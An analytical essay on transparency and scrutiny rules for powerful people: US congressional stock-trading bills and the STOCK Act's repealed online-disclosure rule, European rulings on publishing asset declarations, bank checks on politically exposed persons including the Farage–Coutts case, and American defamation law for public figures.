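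Most of the criticism concerned this gap. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the bill "doesn't ban stock trading in Congress or anywhere else". Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican who voted for it, wanted members to own mutual funds instead of individual shares. Democrats also objected that Republicans had added an unrelated photo ID requirement for voters. In the Senate, where ending debate takes 60 votes, the bill failed 53 to 47, according to Freedom Bunker's *Speaker-In-Waiting Jeffries Is A ‘No’ On Banning Congress From Buying Stocks* (2026), a post on a partisan blog.

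Members of both parties had already introduced a stricter bill in September 2025, the Restore Trust in Congress Act, which would make members sell their individual shares within 90 days of taking office. Roll Call reports that the effort fell apart when Democratic leaders demanded that any ban also cover the president and vice president. Griffiths (2026) notes in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back* that the bill never got a committee hearing.

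Steil reintroduced his bill in the autumn without the voter identification rule. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader who is due to become speaker on 3 January 2027, called it "cosmetic" on 30 November because members could keep their portfolios. The next day Republican leaders withdrew it from the floor. A group of hardline Republicans had demanded a complete ban that also covered the White House, according to *Speaker Johnson forced to pull stock trading bill after GOP revolt*, a CNN report reprinted by Kahawatungu. The leaders argued in a meeting that afternoon that a complete ban could hurt members financially.

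That argument is a version of the worry that strict rules keep good people out of politics, and it is weaker against a ban on trading shares than against disclosure. A ban on individual shares doesn't expose anyone's family to kidnappers, and members could still buy index funds. On Eggers and Hainmueller's figures, the average member between 2004 and 2008 would have ended up richer with index funds. A ban would cost more for someone who had to sell a large holding at once and pay tax on the gain, but Congress could let members postpone that tax, as executive branch officials already can.

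By 3 December Republicans had provisionally agreed on a broader bill. HeadTopics' *Congreso propone prohibir acciónes a legisladores, Trump y jueces* reports that they started from a proposal by Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican. It would ban share trading by senior officials in all three branches of government, and negotiators expected to add a ban on betting on events such as elections in prediction markets. They had not settled the exceptions. They were aiming for a vote on 9 December, according to HeadTopics' *米下院共和党、株取引禁止法案で合意に近づく 大統領も対象に*, a Japanese version of the same CNN story. Griffiths instead describes a House vote on 2 December as clearing the way for Steil's narrower bill, so the reports conflict on which bill was moving forward.

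| Bill | Whom it covers | What it would do | Position on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Insider Trading Act (Steil) | Members of Congress, spouses, dependent children | Stop purchases of listed shares, allow existing holdings, require notice of sales | First version blocked in the Senate; second version withdrawn on 1 December |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act | Members of Congress, but not the president | Make members sell individual shares within 90 days | No committee hearing |
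| Fitzpatrick's proposal | Senior officials in all three branches | Ban share trading, with exceptions undecided | House vote planned for 9 December |

Fitzpatrick's proposal would do the most to match the rules to officials' power. A ban limited to Congress would leave out the president, whom the criminal conflict-of-interest statute already exempts. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said on 2 December that he didn't think Donald Trump would object to a trading ban that covered the executive branch. Trump had been angry in July 2025, when a Senate committee backed a ban amid an argument over whether it should include the executive branch.

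Democrats have promised to bring their own ban to the floor early in 2027. They have not yet agreed whether it should force members to sell what they own or only stop them from buying more.

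## When does publishing officials' finances go too far?

The STOCK Act of 2012 set rules for American officials' share trades and required their complete financial reports to be published online. Congress repealed most of the publication requirement a year later. European courts have ruled on similar laws.

### The rule that Congress repealed

The first version of the *Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act of 2012* covered only members of Congress and their staff, but the Senate added senior executive branch employees before passing it. Section 11 required agencies to post each public financial disclosure report on their websites within 30 days of filing, starting by 31 August 2012. It also gave the Office of Government Ethics 18 months to set up a database that anyone could search and sort without logging in. Section 8 gave the House and Senate the same duties for the reports of members,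 candidates and congressional staff.

The executive branch rule covered about 28,000 people. Their reports were already legally public, but readers had to request each one from the agencies. The Center for Effective Government's *Federal Government Increases Online Access to Conflict-of-Interest Data* argued for posting them online because disclosure helps officials deal with conflicts of interest before they make decisions, and transparency lets the public hold them accountable for doing so.

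On 19 July 2012, fourteen former senior security officials wrote to congressional leaders to object to publishing officials' financial reports. They included Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, and Michael Mukasey, a former attorney general. They warned that kidnappers could use the reports to choose targets, and that foreign intelligence services could use them to find officials with debts and blackmail them.

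The Senior Executives Association, which represents career federal executives, sued on 2 August along with other groups and individuals. Later that month Congress moved the rule's starting date to 30 September. On 13 September, in *Senior Executives Association et al v. United States of America et al*, Judge Alexander Williams Jr. of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland blocked the rule until the end of October. Congress then delayed it until 8 December and commissioned a study of the risks. In December it delayed the rule again, until 15 April 2013.

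Williams had to weigh the employees' privacy against the government's interest in preventing corruption. He relied on *Walls v. City of Petersburg*, a 1990 appeals court ruling about an administrator who lost her job for refusing to list her debts on a city questionnaire. The city won, but it had asked for limited information and kept the answers in a cabinet that was locked at night and accessible to only four people. Williams thought posting reports on the internet was nearly the opposite. OGE had expected about 450 requests a year for reports under the old system, while the new law would put nearly 28,000 reports online every year.

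The government argued that employees could not expect privacy for information that anyone could already request. In March 2013, Judge Williams of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected this argument and refused to dismiss the privacy claim. He found that the new rule exposed people so much more than the old one that the change was "a difference in kind". The government also argued that publication would raise public confidence and discourage unsuitable people from entering public service, but he found these aims too general to outweigh the employees' privacy.

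His rulings are weaker support for the employees than they may seem. Both were provisional, the government had not answered the privacy argument when he issued the first, and Congress changed the law before he could reach a final judgment.

In its study, released on 28 March 2013, the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit body of experts on government, recommended suspending the posting rule indefinitely. According to Federal News Network, the academy found that posting would create an "unwarranted risk to national security and law enforcement" and would do little to deter conflicts of interest. It also considered identity theft a plausible threat. Roll Call's *STOCK Act Endangers National Security, Report Says* (2013) reports that the academy compared the situation to a frog in slowly heating water, because a lot of information about senior officials was already online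 and the financial reports might be the last few degrees.

OGE's director endorsed the recommendation on 5 April. The Senate passed a repeal on 11 April and the House passed it the next day. President Obama signed it on 15 April, the day posting was due to start.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 113-7* (2013) kept online posting of financial disclosure reports for the president, the vice president, members of Congress, candidates for Congress, and Senate-confirmed officials on the top two levels of the pay scale for political appointees. These levels include Cabinet secretaries and some of their deputies. Assistant secretaries, who also need Senate confirmation, are on a lower level, so the law no longer requires anyone to post their reports online.

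| Whose report | Under the 2012 law | After April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| President, vice president, top Senate-confirmed officials | Online, in a searchable database | Online, with no duty to make the data searchable |
| Members of Congress and candidates | Online, in a searchable database | Online, with no duty to make the data searchable |
| Congressional staff | Online, in a searchable database | On request |
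| Other senior executive branch staff | Online, in a searchable database | On request |

Congress also made electronic filing optional. The House, the Senate and OGE still had to build systems for it, but officials could keep filing on paper, and scans of handwritten forms are hard to search.

### Correction or retreat?

On one reading, Congress corrected a mistake. It had extended a bill about its own members to cover thousands of career employees, and a judge, a commissioned study and the government's ethics office all then found the result excessive. Carol Bonosaro, president of the Senior Executives Association, told Government Executive (2013) that lawmakers had made the right decision.

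The Sunlight Foundation called the repeal an "epic failure". Lisa Rosenberg, who spoke for the foundation, acknowledged the concern that some provisions would put government employees at risk, but the foundation thought Congress had gone well beyond addressing that concern. The way Congress passed the bill also made people suspicious. Bangor Daily News' *Congress slips through bill to block online financial disclosure* (2013) reports that both chambers used shortcut procedures, and The Washington Times (2013) reports that they gave little public notice. Jay Carney, the White House press secretary, defended the signing by pointing out that both houses had passed the bill unanimously.

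The critics' strongest argument concerns the searchable database. The plaintiffs in Maryland didn't represent members of Congress, or even the president and the Cabinet, so Williams's rulings gave Congress no reason to make its own members' reports harder to search. The National Academy did want to suspend unrestricted access to searchable data. McDermott, writing for the trade publication FierceGovernmentIT, quotes its warning about exposing "high value targets", but the review he describes concerned senior federal employees. Dropping the search requirement probably protected members from journalists more than from spies. A foreign spy can still open a particular senator's report online, but a reporter who wants to know which of 535 members bought defence shares before a vote has much more work to do.

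The evidence for taking career employees' reports offline is better, although the claim that posting them would hardly deter conflicts of interest is uncertain. Djankov and colleagues found less perceived corruption in countries where the public could see declarations, but they studied members of parliament and counted declarations as public even if people had to view them in person. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of posting civil servants' reports online.

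### What a report contains and who can find it

The American dispute involved two harms. An official may suffer because of what a report contains, such as the name of a creditor or a spouse's investments, or because anyone anywhere can find the report and compare it with thousands of others. Posting a report doesn't change its contents, so Williams's "difference in kind" concerned only access.

Suppose a foreign intelligence officer wants to find an American diplomat who is short of money. Under the application system, he has to send the right agency a separate form for each diplomat he can name, then wait. He can lie on the forms, but they leave a record. With a sortable database, he could rank every senior diplomat by debt in a few minutes without knowing any of their names beforehand.

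The same obstacles also deter honest readers. If each of the 450 requests OGE expected was for one report, outsiders would see fewer than 2% of reports. OGE's reviewers mostly take entries at face value, so nobody would question most of what officials write.

The two harms need different remedies. A legislature can reduce the first harm by removing entries from the form or from the published copy, and the second by limiting who can read it or how they can search it. In 2013 Congress changed only access to the forms. Career executives still report the same debts and family investments, while the finances of a Cabinet secretary's family are still posted online with the secretary's own.

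### Local councillors and French civil servants

In *Wypych v. Poland* (2005), a Polish local councillor complained to the European Court of Human Rights about a law that required councillors to declare their finances and property for publication on the internet. The court accepted that this interfered with his private life but found it justified, and declared his complaint inadmissible. It reasoned that the public has a legitimate interest in open local politics, and that online access, which had counted against the American rule, supported the Polish one because the duty to declare would have little practical effect if people could not easily read the declarations.

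In October 2013, the French Constitutional Council struck down parts of two transparency laws before they took effect. Parliament had passed them after the budget minister, Jérôme Cahuzac, admitted to having a secret foreign bank account. The council let the laws require a wide range of officials to file declarations with HATVP. But it barred publication of declarations from people in administrative posts, as opposed to elected or ministerial ones, because it found that publication had no direct link to the law's purpose and intruded too far on their privacy. French rules still follow this distinction. The council also struck down a duty to declare the jobs of parents and children, but allowed the same requirement for spouses and partners.

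### The Lithuanian case

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, gave the fullest account of what makes publication excessive in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), known as *OT* after the initials used for the man who brought the case. OT was not an official, but he ran an environmental organisation that received public money, and Lithuanian law required the heads of such bodies to declare their private interests. In 2018 the national ethics commission found that he had broken the law by not filing a declaration.

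OT argued that he had no public powers, and that publication would invade his privacy and that of the people he would have to name. The commission published most of each declaration on its website. According to the Lithuanian Government, it had published nothing about OT because he had never filed one, so the case concerned the publication that would have followed if he had.

Lithuania published declarations online for a very long list of people, including ministers and judges but also doctors, dentists and pharmacists in public health care, and unpaid advisers to politicians. They had to name their spouse or partner, describe transactions worth more than €3,000 and identify relatives or acquaintances who might create a conflict of interest.

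Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that limits privacy needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim. It must also pass the proportionality test, which requires it to suit that aim, go no further than strictly necessary, and do enough good to justify the harm. The Lithuanian rule easily met the first three requirements. A statute set it out, it aimed to prevent corruption, and the judges accepted that officials have more reason to act impartially when the public can see their interests.

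The judges questioned whether the rule was necessary, since a measure is unnecessary if a less intrusive one would work just as well. They held that the answer depends on the country, the information and the importance of the person's duties, including their place in the hierarchy, their public powers and their control over public money. The Lithuanian government itself told them that a simple declaration of impartiality was enough for people in OT's position, whom it had already removed from the general rule in 2020. The judges also saw no sign that the legislature had considered giving access to fewer people.

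The ethics commission defended publication by saying it didn't have enough staff to check every declaration. The judges replied that a lack of resources can never justify interfering with fundamental rights, and that Lithuania should give the commission what it needs.

This is the least convincing part of the judgment. The judges compared publication with an inspectorate that works properly, which many countries don't have. If a government neither funds its inspectors nor publishes the forms, nobody checks them. The judges accepted that the balance may differ between countries with their level of corruption, but a very corrupt country is also likely to have a weak inspectorate.

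Even a necessary measure must fairly balance its benefits and harms. The judges considered the harm serious because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and because the entries combined give a detailed picture of a private life. An unlimited number of people could see that picture, including advertisers and criminals. They held that publishing most of the declaration of every head of a publicly funded body went too far, but that publishing certain entries might be justified.

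| Entry in the declaration | Could Lithuania post it online for someone like OT? |
|---|---|
| His business interests and memberships | Possibly, depending on his decision-making power |
| His partner's business interests and memberships, without a name | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Gifts worth more than €150, except from close relatives | Possibly, on the same condition |
| His partner's name | No |
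| Names of relatives or acquaintances who might create a conflict | No |
| All transactions worth more than €3,000 | No |

The judges also held that information counts as sensitive if a reader can infer something sensitive from it. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, forbids processing data about a person's sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. After *OT*, that protection can cover a partner's name, even if the name itself isn't sensitive.

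### Rank, relatives and access

The decisions agree that exposure should depend on a person's position, but they measure position differently. Congress kept the disclosures of top executive-branch officials online and removed those of career staff. The French council separated elected and ministerial posts from administrative ones, and the EU judges looked at how much power a person has over decisions and money. These measures can conflict. A councillor in a small Polish town controls far less than an American career executive who runs a national programme, but the councillor's declaration goes online and the executive's doesn't. Voters need information about candidates that they don't need about civil servants, so election may justify some exposure even when the office carries little power.

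The agreement on relatives is mainly European. The French council and the EU judges removed family details they thought the public did not need, and the EU judges suggested publishing a partner's interests without the name. Readers could still see that a procurement chief's household owns part of a building firm. Congress protected the families of career staff only by taking whole reports offline, and did nothing for the families of top officials.

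Both Williams and the EU judges treated putting a report online as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification, even where the duty to file is lawful. Later in 2022, the EU judges used similar reasoning against public registers of company owners. The Polish decision shows that online access can meet that standard for elected politicians. None of these rulings prevents a country from posting a prime minister's own assets and debts, although after *OT* an EU government would struggle to justify naming the prime minister's partner.

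## Why do banks check politicians and their relatives more closely?

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from so that its owner can spend it openly. A minister might ask for a bribe to be paid as a consultancy fee to his cousin's company, which might then buy him a house.

Such money usually passes through a bank at some point, so governments require banks to look more closely at customers who hold high office. The rule comes from Recommendation 12 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering. The recommendation covers politically exposed persons (PEPs), who are people who hold or have held a prominent public function.

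FATF's *Politically Exposed Persons (Recommendations 12 and 22)* (2013) lists heads of state, senior politicians, judges, military officers, important party officials and the executives of state-owned companies as examples. FATF doesn't fix a rank, because the power that comes with a title can vary widely between countries, but it excludes middle-ranking and junior officials. The French clerk therefore isn't a politically exposed person, and the American contracting officer probably isn't either.

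The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) describes the extra checks on politically exposed persons as preventive and says that the status does not imply a crime. A bank that turns people away simply because they hold office goes against FATF's recommendation.

### Foreign and domestic office-holders

The Financial Action Task Force made the checks compulsory for foreign office-holders in June 2003. In February 2012 it extended them to domestic office-holders and the leaders of international organisations. A politically exposed person (PEP) counts as foreign if another country gave them their position, whatever their nationality. A British citizen who lives in London but serves as a minister in another country's government is a foreign PEP to a British bank.

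Under FATF's standard, banks must always treat a foreign PEP as high risk. They assess domestic PEPs case by case and need to apply extra checks only where the risk is higher. One reason for the difference is that a bank in London may have little idea what a deputy minister abroad normally earns. Another is that corrupt officials tend to hide their money outside their own country.

Scrutiny doesn't always rise with power. A British bank may examine another country's deputy fisheries minister more closely than the British prime minister. FATF warns governments not to assume that domestic politicians are always safer than foreign ones, because in some countries they may be just as risky.

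### Enhanced due diligence

Banks have to identify every customer, and they do additional work, called enhanced due diligence, on riskier ones. For politically exposed persons (PEPs), this means getting senior approval, asking where the customer's money came from and monitoring the account more closely. A London bank would make these checks if, for example, a deputy mining minister from abroad wanted to deposit £3 million.

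Someone senior at the bank must approve the account, so the employee who brought in the deposit can't open it alone. FATF suggests that banks use a committee that includes the head of anti-money-laundering work and records its decision in writing.

The bank must also take reasonable steps to establish where this £3 million came from (the source of funds) and how the minister acquired everything he owns (the source of wealth). If he sold a house, the sale explains the funds, but the bank still needs to know how he could afford the house on a government salary. FATF suggests that banks ask such customers for the asset declarations they filed in their own countries, though an official who lied to the inspectors will probably show the bank the same false form.

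Once the account is open, the bank has to keep comparing the payments with what it knows about the minister. If a mining company starts paying him, the bank should find out why. It may close the account, and if it suspects that the money comes from crime, it should tell the financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects such reports.

### How the checks differ from disclosure

An official who files a financial disclosure knows what the form contains and who can read it, but a politically exposed person may not know that their bank has classified them as one. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tells banks not to rely on customers to declare this status, partly because many don't know the definition. Banks also search the news and buy commercial databases, which FATF warns can be out of date or mix up people with similar names.

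The bank publishes nothing, so these checks avoid the main harm that worried the EU judges in the Lithuanian case. But unlike an ethics office, a bank can refuse an account, and it may give no reason. One British bank told customers in a template letter that "we won't be able to tell you why your account(s) has been closed". In Britain, a PEP can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

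FATF tells banks to apply the same checks to officials' relatives and close associates as to officials themselves. Close associates may include lovers, business partners and prominent members of the same party. A foreign minister's infant son faces the same checks as his father for as long as the father remains a politically exposed person.

Most relatives and associates of officials never sought office. The usual justification for checking them is that a corrupt official can move money through them, so the checks depend on their possible usefulness to a powerful person rather than their own power. They can outnumber the officials. *The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (2024), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, examined 15 firms, which had 8,234 British politically exposed persons as customers and 10,989 of their relatives and associates.

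### Nigel Farage and Coutts

In July 2023 Nigel Farage, a Brexit campaigner and former leader of the UK Independence Party, said that the private bank Coutts had closed his account because it disagreed with his politics. Alliance News' *NatWest CEO apologises to Nigel Farage after Coutts closure row* (2023) reports that Alison Rose, chief executive of NatWest, which owns Coutts, apologised for "deeply inappropriate comments" about him in official papers. FStech's *Coutts de-banking of Farage deemed lawful by independent review* reports that she also admitted giving the BBC inaccurate information about the closure.

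The papers support part of Farage's claim. *UK Regulator Probes NatWest and Coutts Bank Over Account Closures* (2023) reports that Coutts wanted to end its relationship with Farage partly because he was at odds with its "position as an inclusive organization".

NatWest hired the law firm Travers Smith to investigate. In October 2023 the firm concluded that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, because Coutts was losing a significant amount of money on Farage. Coutts's concern for its reputation had supported the decision but not driven it, according to The Irish Times' *NatWest admits to ‘serious failings’ over treatment of Nigel Farage* (2023). Travers Smith also criticised how the bank reached the decision, told Farage about it and handled his confidential information. The FCA disclosed the same day that it was investigating both banks.

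Farage called the review a whitewash and said the word Brexit appeared 86 times in the file Coutts held on him. If his count is right, it shows staff paid attention to his politics, but not that they would have closed a profitable customer's account over them. Travers Smith's finding also has a weakness, because the firm was working for the bank's owner and had to judge how much each of several motives mattered.

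The Farage case is less relevant to Recommendation 12 than its fame suggests. The bank's concerns about losing money on him and about its reputation were not findings about money laundering. Farage had also lost his seat in the European Parliament when Britain left the EU in January 2020. Under the FCA's guidance, a bank would have needed a specific reason to still treat him as a PEP in 2023 because of that seat.

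His case shows the danger of giving private firms this much discretion. FATF had warned ten years earlier that where governments don't make clear who counts as a PEP, managers' political preferences or business interests may influence the decision. NatWest promised to ignore customers' lawful beliefs when deciding whether to close accounts, and to review its treatment of PEPs.

### Britain narrows the rule

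British members of parliament had complained for years that banks demanded too much information from them and refused services to them and their relatives. In June 2023, a few weeks before the Coutts papers came out, Parliament passed an act requiring the government to change the rule and the FCA to review how firms applied it. As with the American ban on share trading, legislators were deciding how strict a rule on themselves should be.

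*The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2023* (2023) took effect on 10 January 2024. Banks must now start by assuming that a domestic PEP presents less risk than a foreign one, and must do less checking unless they find some other risk. The same applies to relatives and associates. The FCA had advised firms to treat British PEPs as lower risk since 2017, so the change mainly made existing advice legally binding. British banks must still ask about the wealth of every PEP, which is more than FATF requires for low-risk domestic ones.

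For its 2024 review, the FCA wrote to more than 1,000 PEPs and received 65 replies, mostly from parliamentarians. The most common complaints were that banks asked for too much information and refused or closed accounts with little explanation. The FCA then studied the policies of 15 firms and read 40 customer files from five of them.

Seven of the 15 firms defined politically exposed persons (PEPs) or their relatives and associates too broadly. One counted senior executives of international sports organisations as PEPs, and another counted union representatives as close associates. In the year to June 2023, the 15 firms turned away or dropped about 0.7% of their British PEPs and 0.6% of the relatives and associates. One firm accounted for about two thirds of these cases.

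All the firms said they had acted because of financial crime concerns, not PEP status. The FCA found nothing in the files to contradict this, but 40 files are a small sample. The firms' figures also include customers who didn't provide information the bank asked for, so someone who refused an unreasonable request could be counted as a financial crime case.

The FCA's revised guidance, *The treatment of politically exposed persons for anti-money laundering purposes* (2025), limits the British list to "truly prominent" positions. The list includes ministers, members of parliament and the devolved legislatures, and Supreme Court judges, but no other judges and nobody in local government. In the civil service, it normally includes only permanent secretaries, who run the departments, and their deputies.

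The guidance also separates people on the list by what they can do. An opposition member of parliament is probably lower risk, while someone who can influence large public contracts or mining licences is higher risk. This comes closer to measuring power than most disclosure laws do. The FCA also treats strict public disclosure requirements as a sign of lower risk, so officials subject to them may have to tell their bank less.

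### The EU's wider rule

By contrast, the EU's Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, requires the same three measures for politically exposed persons (PEPs) from inside and outside the EU, according to the text on Better Regulation, a legal information site. A new EU authority has until 10 July 2027 to issue guidelines on how much risk different categories of PEP present. The duties also apply to other businesses, including estate agents, art dealers and casinos, according to the list on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database.

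The regulation also covers the heads of towns and regions with at least 50,000 inhabitants. The mayor of a French town of 60,000 will be a PEP, while the leader of Birmingham's council, which serves more than a million people, isn't one under the British guidance.

| | FATF's standard | United Kingdom | EU from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checks on domestic PEPs | Only if the risk is higher | Always, but lighter unless another risk appears | Always |
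| Leader of a domestic city of 200,000 people | Each country decides | Not a PEP | PEP |
| Brothers and sisters | Each country decides | Included for all PEPs | Included only for the highest offices, such as ministers |
| After the PEP leaves office | As long as the risk lasts | At least 12 months, longer only for higher-risk people | At least 12 months, and until the risk has gone |
| Relatives after the PEP leaves office | As long as the PEP's own status lasts | Ordinary customers at once | Same rule as for the PEP |

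### After office

A French minister's published declaration is taken down when the minister leaves office, but banks have reason to keep checking former ministers. A company can delay paying for a favour until the minister has left, and a former minister may still influence a successor. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) therefore sets no time limit on these checks and asks banks to consider how senior the person was, what informal influence they still have and whether their new work is connected to their old role.

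The EU follows this approach but sets a minimum period. *Measures for persons who cease to be politically exposed persons* (2024), article 45 of the EU regulation, requires the extra measures to continue for at least 12 months after a person leaves office, and for as long as the former office still creates a risk. Article 46 extends the measures to relatives and associates. In Britain, a bank that continues the measures beyond 12 months must record why.

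Some British firms continued the extra checks for much longer. The FCA found that five of the 15 firms had no suitable procedure for reviewing PEPs who had left office. One firm continued the checks for four years beyond the first 12 months, and two would never remove a former head of state or government from the list. Open-ended rules make this likely, because a bank that ends the checks too early may face a regulator's questions, while the customer bears most of the burden if the bank waits too long.

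### Do the checks catch corrupt money?

There is little evidence that these checks work. FATF says that case studies confirm the risk of officials laundering money, which supports having a rule but doesn't show that it works. Many of the cases are examples of failure. Banks often knew within about a year that they were dealing with a politically exposed person and still didn't apply the checks. International assessments of the 2003 rules also found that countries struggled to put them into practice.

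The FCA tested whether firms followed its guidance and treated customers fairly, and did not estimate how much corrupt money they had found. Firms turned away or dropped 0.7% of PEPs, but nobody established that any of these people were corrupt. A better test would measure how often banks' reports about PEPs led the authorities to freeze or confiscate money, and do the same for reports about equally rich customers who had never held office. This would still miss any deterrent effect.

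Officials can also avoid the checks by hiding behind companies, lawyers or agents. A bank that doesn't know who really owns a company can't tell that its customer is a minister, which is one reason governments have set up registers of company owners.

Two cases in the FCA's review suggest that firms sometimes check certain customers too much and others too little. One firm repeatedly contacted a long-standing British customer about money it already knew enough about, and then contacted the customer's employer. Another checked the wealth of two high-risk customers using only its own systems and never asked them anything. As with asset declarations, a shorter list of people to check could leave staff more time for high-risk customers.

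## Why does American law protect public figures less than private people?

Banks and ethics offices require powerful people to hand over information. American defamation law instead makes it harder for prominent people to win damages when someone publishes a falsehood that harms their reputation. The Supreme Court developed these rules between 1964 and 1976, based on the First Amendment's protection of freedom of speech and of the press.

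### Officials

In March 1960 The New York Times ran a full-page advertisement supporting black students who were protesting in Alabama. It criticised the police and got several facts wrong, such as how many times they had arrested Martin Luther King. L. B. Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of the Montgomery police, sued for libel, although the advertisement didn't name him. Under Alabama law a newspaper could defend itself only by proving that its statements were true, even if it had been careful. A jury awarded Sullivan $500,000.

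The Supreme Court overturned a libel award against the newspaper in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It ruled that public officials can't recover damages for a falsehood about their official conduct unless they prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The justices reasoned that people inevitably make mistakes in free debate, and that critics who must guarantee every fact will hold back true statements they may not be able to prove in court.

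The term "actual malice" is misleading, because it refers to what the publisher believed about the story's truth, not to spite. A reporter can loathe a mayor, publish a false story without checking it and still win the mayor's libel suit, so long as the reporter believed the story. The mayor has to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that the reporter knew the story was probably false, which is a higher standard of proof than most civil cases require.

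*Rosenblatt v. Baer* (1966) addressed which officials the rule covers. Baer, who had run a county ski area in New Hampshire, sued over a newspaper column that asked where its money had gone in earlier years. The Court said the rule applies at least to government employees who have, or seem to the public to have, substantial responsibility for government affairs. The job itself must invite scrutiny, so a night watchman accused of stealing state secrets doesn't become a public official just because the accusation is news.

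Libel law's test for a public official depends on responsibility, while American financial disclosure depends mostly on pay grade. Lower courts have mostly classed ordinary police officers as public officials because they can arrest people and use force. A patrol officer may therefore have weak protection against libel without having to publish a financial report.

### People outside government

In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures in *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* and a companion case. The Saturday Evening Post had accused Wally Butts of the University of Georgia of conspiring to fix a football game. The Associated Press had wrongly reported what Edwin Walker, a retired general, did during a riot at the University of Mississippi. Neither man was a public official, since Butts was paid by a private alumni association and Walker had left the army.

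Justice John Harlan wanted an easier test for such people, requiring them to show only an extreme departure from responsible reporting. Most of the justices sided with Chief Justice Earl Warren, who preferred to apply the *Sullivan* test. Warren pointed out that people without office may help to settle important public questions, or "by reason of their fame, shape events". His reasoning is close to the scaling principle, because it treats private influence as a kind of power. It fits Walker, who had gone into politics, better than Butts, whose influence hardly went beyond football.

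Butts won anyway because the magazine had relied on a man who said he had overheard a telephone call, even though it had plenty of time to check his story. Walker lost because the Associated Press had a reporter at the riot and was covering urgent news.

Four years later some of the justices proposed dropping the distinction between public and private people. In *Rosenbloom v. Metromedia*, which concerned a seller of nudist magazines, Justice William Brennan argued that the actual malice rule should protect any report on a matter of public interest, whoever it was about, but he didn't get a majority.

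### The two reasons in Gertz

The Court rejected Brennan's approach in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A Chicago policeman had shot and killed a youth, and the family hired a lawyer, Elmer Gertz, to sue him. *American Opinion*, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, claimed that Gertz had helped to frame the policeman. It also called Gertz a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. These claims were false, and the managing editor had done nothing to check them.

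The U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons for protecting Gertz better than a politician. The first was that officials and public figures usually have better access to the media than private people do, so they have a more realistic chance of what the Court called "self-help", which means contradicting the lie or correcting the error in public. Private people are therefore easier to harm, and the state has more reason to protect them.

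The justices considered their second reason more important. People who seek office accept closer scrutiny, and the public has a legitimate interest in "anything which might touch on an official's fitness for office", including dishonesty in private life. Most public figures have also taken on prominent roles or pushed themselves into a controversy to influence its outcome. Private people have done none of this, so the justices considered them "more deserving of recovery" as well as more vulnerable.

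The justices knew that neither reason holds for everyone. They admitted that many deserving plaintiffs would lose, including some whom publishers had lied about deliberately. But they thought that weighing each person's circumstances separately would make results unpredictable and the lower courts impossible to supervise. They chose fixed categories instead, for much the same reason that legislatures do when they write disclosure laws.

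The second reason also has a logical weakness. People who run for office accept only the risks that the law leaves them with, so if the law fully protected officials against careless falsehoods, candidates wouldn't be accepting that risk. Even if their choice to run shows that they were warned, it can't show that the rule is right. Most of the justification has to come from the public's need to discuss people with power, which was the original concern in *Sullivan*.

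The ruling let each state decide how much fault a private person must prove, as long as the state requires some. Many states chose negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. But private people who prove only negligence can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental anguish. Gertz got a new trial, and in 1981 a second jury found actual malice and awarded him $400,000.

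### Who counts as a public figure

*Gertz* distinguishes people who are public figures for all purposes from those who are public figures only on a particular subject. The justices also said that someone might become a public figure without choosing to, but thought this must be "exceedingly rare". In 1985 a federal appeals court put an air traffic controller in this group because he had been on duty when an airliner crashed near Washington in 1974.

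| Category | How a person gets there | When they must prove actual malice |
|---|---|---|
| Public official | Has responsibility for government affairs | For falsehoods about official conduct or fitness for office |
| All-purpose public figure | Has general fame or pervasive power and influence | On every subject |
| Limited-purpose public figure | Joins a public controversy to influence it | On that controversy |
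| Involuntary public figure | Is drawn into a controversy | On that controversy |
| Private person | None of these | Only to win presumed or punitive damages, if the subject is of public concern |

The limited-purpose category adjusts protection to a person's role better than the others do. Someone who campaigns against a new airport has to prove actual malice to win a libel suit over a false story about the campaign, but not over one about their marriage. Once the actual malice test applies, though, it doesn't get stricter as a person's power grows, so a president and a college football coach face the same test. Courts have also generally held that time alone doesn't end public-figure status.

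*Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976) shows that being well known doesn't always make someone a public figure. Mary Alice Firestone had married into the family that owned the tyre company, and Florida newspapers covered her divorce at length. *Time* magazine reported that her husband had won the divorce on grounds of extreme cruelty and adultery, but the judge had not found her guilty of adultery. *Time* argued that she was a public figure because she moved in Palm Beach society and had held press conferences during the case, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

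The Court disagreed, because she had no special prominence in public affairs and a divorce isn't a public controversy just because people enjoy reading about it. It also pointed out that she had to go to court to end her marriage, so she had hardly volunteered for public attention. It still set aside her $100,000 award, because no court had decided whether *Time* was at fault. The ruling distinguishes fame from influence for people known only in their own circle, but it doesn't help a film star, whose fame may be general enough to make her a public figure on every subject.

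### True facts about private lives

Defamation law covers only false statements. Someone who wants damages over a true story has to sue for invasion of privacy, where actual malice is irrelevant because nobody disputes the facts.

Most states follow a rule similar to section 652D of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under this rule, publishers are liable for publicising a private fact if doing so would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the fact is "not of legitimate concern to the public". The second condition, called the newsworthiness test, leaves prominent people little protection because the public has a legitimate interest in much of what they do, including parts of their home lives.

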